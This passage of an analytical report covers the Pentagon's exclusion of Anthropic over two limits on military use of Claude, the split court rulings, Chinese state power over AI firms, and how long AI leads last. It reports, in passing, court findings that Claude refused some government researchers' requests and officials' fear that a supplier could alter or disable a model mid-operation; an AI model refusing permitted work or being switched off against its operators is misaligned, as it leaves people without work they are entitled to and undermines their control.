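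The government did threaten compulsion. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended the meeting and described it, and the government did not dispute her account in court. Hegseth never carried out this part of the threat.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president order companies to put government contracts ahead of other work. In 2020 Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators. It is unclear whether the Act could force an AI company to sell on terms it has rejected. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may normally turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied.

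An order under the Act could also have required Anthropic to drop its contractual limits, or to retrain Claude to perform tasks it had been trained to refuse. Anthropic could have dropped the limits in an afternoon by changing the agreement. Retraining Claude would have required work from its staff. A court might hesitate to force engineers to do that work, and they could have done it badly in many ways.

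Lin pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

### The ban

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it six months to stop, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that time.

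A little over an hour later, Hegseth went further. He ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which rent it computing power and also work for the Pentagon.

On 3 March Hegseth signed two formal designations, each under a different statute. The government's entire written case was a four-page memo, dated 2 March, by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat", partly because it was "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

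The Pentagon found replacements almost immediately. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban, and by 1 May xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply AI for classified systems, as Harris and Cho report.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the two designations had different routes of appeal. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in Lin's court in San Francisco.

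The statute in Lin's case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Congress was worried about foreign intelligence services hiding faulty or malicious code in military equipment. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, because the law was about covert acts and the company had stated its position openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on a contract term.

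She also found that the government had skipped steps the law required. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure would do, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, had written it instead. The government's reasons also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future versions.

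Lin also ruled for Anthropic on constitutional grounds. She concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising the government, which violates the First Amendment's protection of speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. But she rejected its claim that Trump had no authority to issue his order, and left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other firms.

The 2018 statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a covered product or system, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought the statute concerns what a supplier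 does to a product, not why the supplier does it.

Katsas noted that Claude had refused some requests from government researchers, and that the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad. On this basis, he concluded that officials could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

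The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. As for the operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor a question, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. But the D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, not whether Claude was actually dangerous, and it read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

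The majority's worry about future models has some basis. A company that trains a model influences what the model will refuse, and no test can cover every situation in a war. But both points apply to every AI developer. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and objected that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. If Katsas's reading stands, it could apply to any software supplier that builds limits into its product, although the government must still show that the risk justifies exclusion.

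Both courts could be right about the designation each reviewed, since one statute requires an adversary and the other does not. Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile, because they attributed different motives to decisions that the same people made in the same week. Lin found that officials acted because Anthropic had criticised them in public, while the D.C. Circuit found that they acted because the company refused a contract term they considered essential.

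On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before all its active judges. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. The exclusion remains in force.

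### Exclusion and compulsion

A government can end a company's refusal by compelling it to comply, while excluding the company makes refusal expensive but still possible. The Trump administration threatened compulsion but used several kinds of exclusion, with different results in court.

| Measure against Anthropic | Effect | Legal outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying from someone else | Loss of Pentagon business | Nobody disputed this power |
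| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Exclusion from national security systems | Struck down |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | Upheld; rehearing request pending |
| Order to all federal agencies | Loss of civilian government business | Unlawful as most of the agencies sued had applied it |
| Ban on commercial activity with defence contractors | Possible loss of partners and suppliers | Struck down; the government admitted it had no statutory basis |
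| Defense Production Act order | Forced supply without the two limits | Threatened, never issued |

Contractors can still use Claude for their other customers. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, during the first stage of the California case, government lawyers said the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. This ban was far narrower than the one Hegseth had announced online.

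In June, in a separate matter, the government used an export-control order to make Anthropic withhold Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from foreign nationals. The Defense Production Act would instead have forced the company to supply a model. American officials have not yet forced any frontier developer to do that.

The six-month phase-out came closest to testing whether the US government could compel a firm to help it. Trump and Hegseth banned Anthropic but expected it to keep serving the Pentagon during the phase-out, and Trump threatened prosecution if it did not help. Amodei had already offered to help with a changeover, so nobody found out whether the government could have forced him to.

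### Who should set limits on military use

The government's case starts from democratic authority, since voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but not Anthropic's executives. After an early ruling in the government's favour, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

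Another, practical argument is that officers need to know before a battle what their equipment will do. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would be no use to a crew with seconds to stop a missile. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses.

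Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His two limits rest on separate arguments. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks without human control. Anthropic is in a good position to judge this because it trained Claude. The objection would lapse if later models became reliable enough.

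On surveillance, he argued that the people who wrote existing laws did not anticipate AI. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, for example, but until recently they had too few analysts to piece together the lives of millions of people from them. AI could do that work. A promise to act lawfully does not address this objection, which becomes stronger as models improve.

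The legal limits on autonomous weapons are also weak. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. A company's limits are no more permanent. Anthropic dropped most of its own limits during the negotiations, and its next chief executive could drop the rest.

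Most of the government's argument supports buying from someone else, which Anthropic never contested, and does much less to justify punishing a company that has already offered to leave. The best reason for going further is that contractors' products also contained Claude, and ending Anthropic's own contract would not remove it from them. The government made this point in court, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover subcontractors.

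Michael has since described the refusal more broadly. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record contains only the two limits. He may have had Anthropic's commercial terms in mind, which are stricter than the military's.

### Does refusal matter if rivals will supply?

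Anthropic's refusal never left the Pentagon without frontier AI. Something similar had happened on a smaller scale after Google pulled out of Project Maven in 2018 and other companies took on the work. A company can set terms for its own product, but if it can't stop its rivals from selling theirs, its refusal denies the customer very little.

It is unclear whether the refusal prevented either use. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor fully autonomous weapons, according to WFMD, an American radio station. If so, the Pentagon pressed hard for permission it did not plan to use, and Anthropic gave up a large customer without preventing either use. Both sides may still have thought the principle justified the dispute. A later administration could want these uses, and the "all lawful use" contracts would already be in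 place.

Replacing Claude took longer than signing contracts with its rivals. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to do it, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. The government also wanted Anthropic's newest work. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's cybersecurity model. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Anthropic had more influence over an agency that wanted Mythos than over one that only needed a model to summarise documents and could use a rival's.

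The cost to Anthropic was serious but bearable. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the ban, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but Lin blocked most of them within a month. The company raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

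A firm that sold mainly to the armed forces could not have taken the same risk. Trade associations told Lin that government contractors feared similar treatment without warning. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives them more reason to fear it, and the next company may give in before a disagreement becomes public.

Some staff at rival companies disagreed with their employers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity. If enough developers refused the same use, the Pentagon would have no easy substitute, but each developer gains business when another refuses.

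A firm's refusal may still have political effects. A defence bill before Congress in July 2026 would have barred the government from designating a domestic company under the supply-chain law for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a law would protect the right to refuse but would not limit what the military does with other companies' models.

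### What the Chinese state can demand

China's government has wider powers over its companies and faces fewer obstacles in using them. Foreigners most often cite its policy of military-civil fusion, an effort to make the civilian economy and the armed forces share technology, people and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has led the commission overseeing it since that body was created in 2017. The policy covers both civilian use of military technology and military use of civilian technology, and much of it consists of incentives such as investment funds and easier access to military contracts.

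Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that military-civil fusion was still largely an aspiration, and that private firms had trouble breaking into a market that state-owned defence companies dominated. They were disputing American officials, who have often described the policy as if any technology in a Chinese company automatically reached the army. A government that could take what it wanted from firms would have less need for such a policy.

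Several Chinese laws require companies to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when the police or security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property once it has declared a mobilisation, with compensation afterwards. None of these laws clearly obliges a company to build whatever the army wants in peacetime. As written, the American government's power to make companies put defence orders first is comparable.

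The two countries differ more in what a company can do about an order. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company that sued the defence ministry for retaliation would have little hope of winning. It could not count on newspapers to report its side either. In the United States, Anthropic sued for retaliation, got its side reported in the press, and kept most of its business. Even a Chinese firm has had some success in an American court. Lin's order cites a 2026 case in which the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had followed faulty procedure when it listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a Chinese military company, although the court left the listing in place.

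The Party also has people inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch in any organisation with three or more Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. State bodies hold 1% "golden shares" in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance share came with a board seat. These arrangements give officials information and a chance to object early, which may be why open conflicts are rare.

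Party control is best documented where the state wants to stop something. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. Within days they ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app, and Didi left the New York exchange the following year. Together with the earlier crackdown on Alibaba, this leaves little doubt that the Party can stop even the largest private companies. These cases are weaker evidence on whether officials could make an unwilling laboratory do good military research.

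### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

The best public evidence on willing suppliers comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that collects the Chinese military's procurement notices. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 AI contracts from 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, many of them founded after 2010.

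In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou studied a larger set of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three quarters were "nontraditional vendors", firms that reported no state ownership, and about two thirds of those firms were founded in 2010 or later. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with military ties were still among the biggest winners.

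These findings are evidence against the view that private firms are marginal to Chinese military AI, and they suggest that the army gets much of what it needs by paying for it. But the notices leave out secret contracts, which probably include the most sensitive work, and the number of contracts does not show how much they were worth or whether the systems worked. Some firms may also have state investors they did not report.

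The data cannot show how free a company was to refuse. A list of winning bidders leaves out firms that chose not to bid, and it doesn't show whether an official told a winner to bid. Most of the private suppliers are specialists, so their contracts reveal little about the developers of China's leading models. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, one of those developers, was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but the US government did not publish its evidence.

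At least one case suggests that a Chinese company can publicly distance itself from the military. In 2022 the robot maker Unitree signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics and others, pledging not to put weapons on its robots. In 2024 Chinese soldiers appeared at an exercise in Cambodia with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. The company said it did not sell to the army. The authorities do not seem to have punished it for saying so, perhaps because the army could get the robots anyway.

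Many AI models have publicly available weights, so their developers cannot refuse a state access to them. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of leading models, which a Chinese military laboratory can download without a contract or permission. American developers cannot keep their open-weight models from foreign armies either. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military intelligence tool on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not take the model back.

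## How long a lead in AI lasts

A military laboratory can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it does not get the best model. In 2026 open-weight models were about four to ten months behind the best closed ones, whose owners do not release the weights. That short gap fits Horowitz's fast scenario for anyone who only wants to use or copy a model. His slow scenario fits better for building the best models, since Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 had come from the United States.

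### Three ways for AI to spread

The quickest way to get a model is to use it through its owner's service. A ministry can do this on the day of release if the owner is willing to sell, and it soon becomes cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. (A benchmark is a standard test of AI models.)

Another way is to run a copy, which is possible if the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them. The most expensive way is to train an equally good model from scratch. The table shows which powers over the model a government gains in each case, apart from any it has by law.

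| How a government gets AI | To build | To set terms of use | To deny | To stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the owner's service | No | Only by bargaining | No | No |
| Runs a copy | No, but it can modify the copy | Yes, for its copy | Only its own copy | Only its own copy |
| Trains an equal | Yes | Yes, for its own model | Only its own model | Only its own model |

A government that has only a copy of a model has to wait until someone publishes a better one or fails to guard it, while a government that trained its own model can train another. Contracts can mix these arrangements, as when the Pentagon ran its own copy of Claude Gov on Anthropic's terms.

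### Measured lags

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model that scored highest on its index, which combines many benchmarks. It then looked for the last date when the world's best model was not clearly better than that open model.

Their test was lenient toward the open models. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

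Even six months may underestimate the lead. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, perhaps because developers tune them for the public ones. Companies also hold back some of their best models, and an index cannot include a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures the lag separately on public and private benchmarks. For each score on a benchmark, it counts the time between the release of the first closed model to reach that score and the release of the first open one. If OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to reach a score, and DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open one, the lag is 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag was about four to six months on public tests and eight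 to ten on private ones. It was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The private figure could be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly. The method also measures only gaps that an open model has already closed, so it shows how old the best open model's abilities are, but not how long today's best closed model will stay ahead.

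For a government worried about hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is more useful. AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, and in July 2026 it reported a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.
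- In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new.

The upper figure of seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was further behind on the long attack. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a real attacker would do.

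The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, that puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber ability. The two institutes used different tests, so the later estimate doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

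News coverage can make a lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Amodei was talking about hacking, not benchmarks in general. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the low end of his range.

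### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls quickly. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why everyone need not eventually catch up with the leaders even as costs fall.

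"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" expresses a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing for training. The function f combines how much computing a dollar buys with how much performance that computing produces. Better chips or algorithms raise f, which has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance needs less money, so more people can afford it. The "performance effect" is that a given amount of money buys more performance, including for the biggest spenders. By the time a university can afford to train a model as good as last year's best, the companies that built last year's best have used the same improvements to build a better one.

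This simple version assumes that budgets stay the same and everyone has the same methods. In practice, the biggest companies have raised their spending much faster than others, and they publish less than they used to. OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect both changes to widen the gap.

Smaller spenders can catch up on a task once the best programs have little room left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement has little value. Many office tasks may be similar. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that alternatives could cost up to 50 times less.

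But in a contest, the reward may go to whoever is slightly better. Pilz and colleagues cite automated share trading, where a tiny speed advantage can win the trade. Armed forces have both kinds of task, such as routine paperwork, which has a ceiling, and defending a network, which is a contest.

### A worked example

Suppose a company used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, which is what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. A follower can afford 2 × 10²⁵, about as much as GPT-4 took. The gap, G, is 25-fold. If better algorithms and data divide the computing needed for this standard by r each year, they divide it by rᵗ after t years. The follower catches up when rᵗ equals G, so:

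t = ln G / ln r

At r = 3, this takes 2.9 years. At r = 6, it takes 1.8.

The rate of 3 comes from 2024 research by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got 6 by another method. They assume that capability equals k × ln(computing) + b, where k is the benefit from more computing and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. They compared different sizes of model within three families of Meta's Llama, because each family shared one training recipe, and found an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

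This estimate depends on only four models in each family, and the plausible range is 1 to 50. At a rate of 1 the follower never catches up, and at 50 it catches up in about ten months.

Other estimates are just as far apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the rate at about 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian research institute, puts it at 16 to 60. MIRI tracked the models that used the least computing for their level of ability, and included gains from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is 10, but he thinks it could well be anywhere from 2 to 50.

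| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Time to close a 25-fold gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach | 1.6x | 6.8 years |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3x | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 1.4 years |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | 1.2 to 0.8 years |

Cheaper hardware also helps followers catch up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. For a follower with a fixed dollar budget, this shortens the wait from 2.9 years to 2.4, or from 1.8 to 1.6.

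The formula also assumes that new methods help small and large models equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this, reporting that ten years of progress may have made small training runs only about 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the whole field. If so, the biggest spenders gain most from each advance, and a small country or university gains much less than the table suggests. The evidence is limited, though, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger.

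While the follower catches up with one model, the leader builds others. Computing for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If leader and follower both grow at that pace and use the same methods, the follower always has 25 times less computing than the leader and stays ln 25 / ln 5r years behind. That is 14 months if r is 3, and 11 months if r is 6. This calculation illustrates the argument by Pilz and colleagues that the follower keeps reaching new levels but never gets any closer to the leader.

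### Why followers arrive sooner

Followers have caught up faster than the formula predicts. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 six and a half months after Grok 4. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took 86 times less computing to train than Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on the index. At a rate of 6, the formula predicts a gap of two and a half years.

Part of the explanation is that Grok 4 was an inefficient model. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher, apparently using about an eighth as much computing, though Epoch AI calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using an eleventh as much computing. That is still much faster than the formula predicts.

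While efficiency improves, followers can also raise their spending, within whatever limits export controls place on their supply of chips. They can read published research, study released models and hire people who know the methods. But spending alone cannot explain the short lags, because the leaders still spend far more. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models that AISI tested.

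Another shortcut is to train on the answers of a better model, which researchers call distillation. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the model it learned from, with 3% of the computing. Estimates of a follower's training usually leave out the computing that went into the larger model, so a distilled model looks more efficient than it is. We do not know how much of Kimi K2.5's apparent efficiency comes from distillation.

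Distillation makes it easier to approach a leader than to pass one, because the follower needs a better model to learn from. The follower also needs that model's answers, which the leader gives its customers, so selling access makes it easier for others to train a model nearly as good. A company can protect its lead by restricting who may use its newest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it then gives up sales.

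### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of months could settle a conflict depends on AI speeding up AI research. He expected open models to trail the frontier by a couple of years. They currently trail it by much less, although the vast training clusters he had in mind do not exist yet.

Suppose AI made the leader's research five times faster, and a follower got equally good AI six months later. In those six months, the leader would make as much progress as used to take two and a half years. The follower would then speed up too and might remain six months behind, but the difference in what their models could do would be five times as large as before. A steady lag in months therefore doesn't prove that a lead is harmless.

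Whether research would keep accelerating depends on how much more efficient AI becomes when researchers double their total effort. If efficiency more than doubles, each round of progress produces a larger one, and a small lead could grow very quickly. If it less than doubles, progress slows down. According to Ho, existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. He thinks many of them assume too slow a rate of past progress, which makes sustained acceleration look less likely than it should. But they also attribute gains to research that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for this makes sustained acceleration less likely. He leans toward thinking the acceleration would not last, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at about 15%.

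The 2026 evidence that AI is speeding up research is still modest. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which found that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex completed a very demanding piece of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026. Programming is a large part of AI research, so we would expect this early in an acceleration. But the study covers one project, and a programmer who writes four times as much difficult code does not necessarily make four times as many discoveries.

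The need for computing power and the need to coordinate research both count against a runaway lead. A University of Chicago researcher reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most important algorithmic advances took a lot of computing to develop and test, so a company with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for its chips to run experiments. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

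The leading companies are also still close together. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Fable was ahead in software engineering. If one company's research had begun to advance much faster than the others', the gap between them should be growing. Public scores might not show such a gap while the company kept its best model from customers.

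A short lead can matter even without a runaway. AISI says that defenders with access to the best closed models can use the months before open models catch up to find and fix weaknesses. Those months are valuable because a six-month-old model can still do harm. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Pilz and colleagues warn that a head start may help less in biology, where even a superior model might not find a cure for something a weaker one helped design.

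How quickly a lead can be used matters as much as how long it lasts. Closed models stay ahead of open ones for about 180 days, which is how long the Pentagon allowed itself to replace Claude. The developer gets each new model first, so it is in the best position to use a short lead.

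## Whether governments can absorb what firms build

The Pentagon is a good test of whether a government can use what firms build. It has the largest military budget in the world, most of the leading AI developers are American, and it has been buying AI from technology companies since 2017. If it still adopts AI late or badly, the reason is unlikely to be a lack of money or access. Its record shows how hard it is for a government to use AI, but it cannot prove that using AI matters more than inventing it, because the United States also has the best models.

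### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the early technology but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think-tank.

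Palantir's main product for the project is the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images, radar and the positions of friendly forces on one map. In 2024 the American headquarters for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition software marks possible targets. When a user picks one, the system compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could hit it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Anthropic's Claude has supplied the language-model features, which let analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary English.

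The best evidence that the system works comes from exercises that the army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using the system could match the Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history.

Claims about the 2026 war with Iran are harder to judge. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley, quoted in AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*, compared that rate with the 13 or 14 that the army teaches a single fire-support cell to expect. But he was comparing a whole campaign with one team, and he gave no error rate. Horowitz told Texas National Security Review that to judge a military algorithm fairly, it should be compared with whoever did the job before and how well they did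 it. The public figures for Maven cover only speed and staffing.

Horowitz expected little resistance to software that sorts drone footage and much more to software that helps run a battle. Maven has moved from sorting footage towards helping run battles, and every regional command now uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Officers seem to have resisted less than he expected, perhaps because the system speeds up their decisions without changing their aircraft, ships or ranks.

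### A chatbot for three million people

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts with the same ceiling. In December, three years after ChatGPT came out, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI service for its roughly three million military and civilian staff. The service's first model was Gemini, from Google, which had left Maven seven years earlier. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026.

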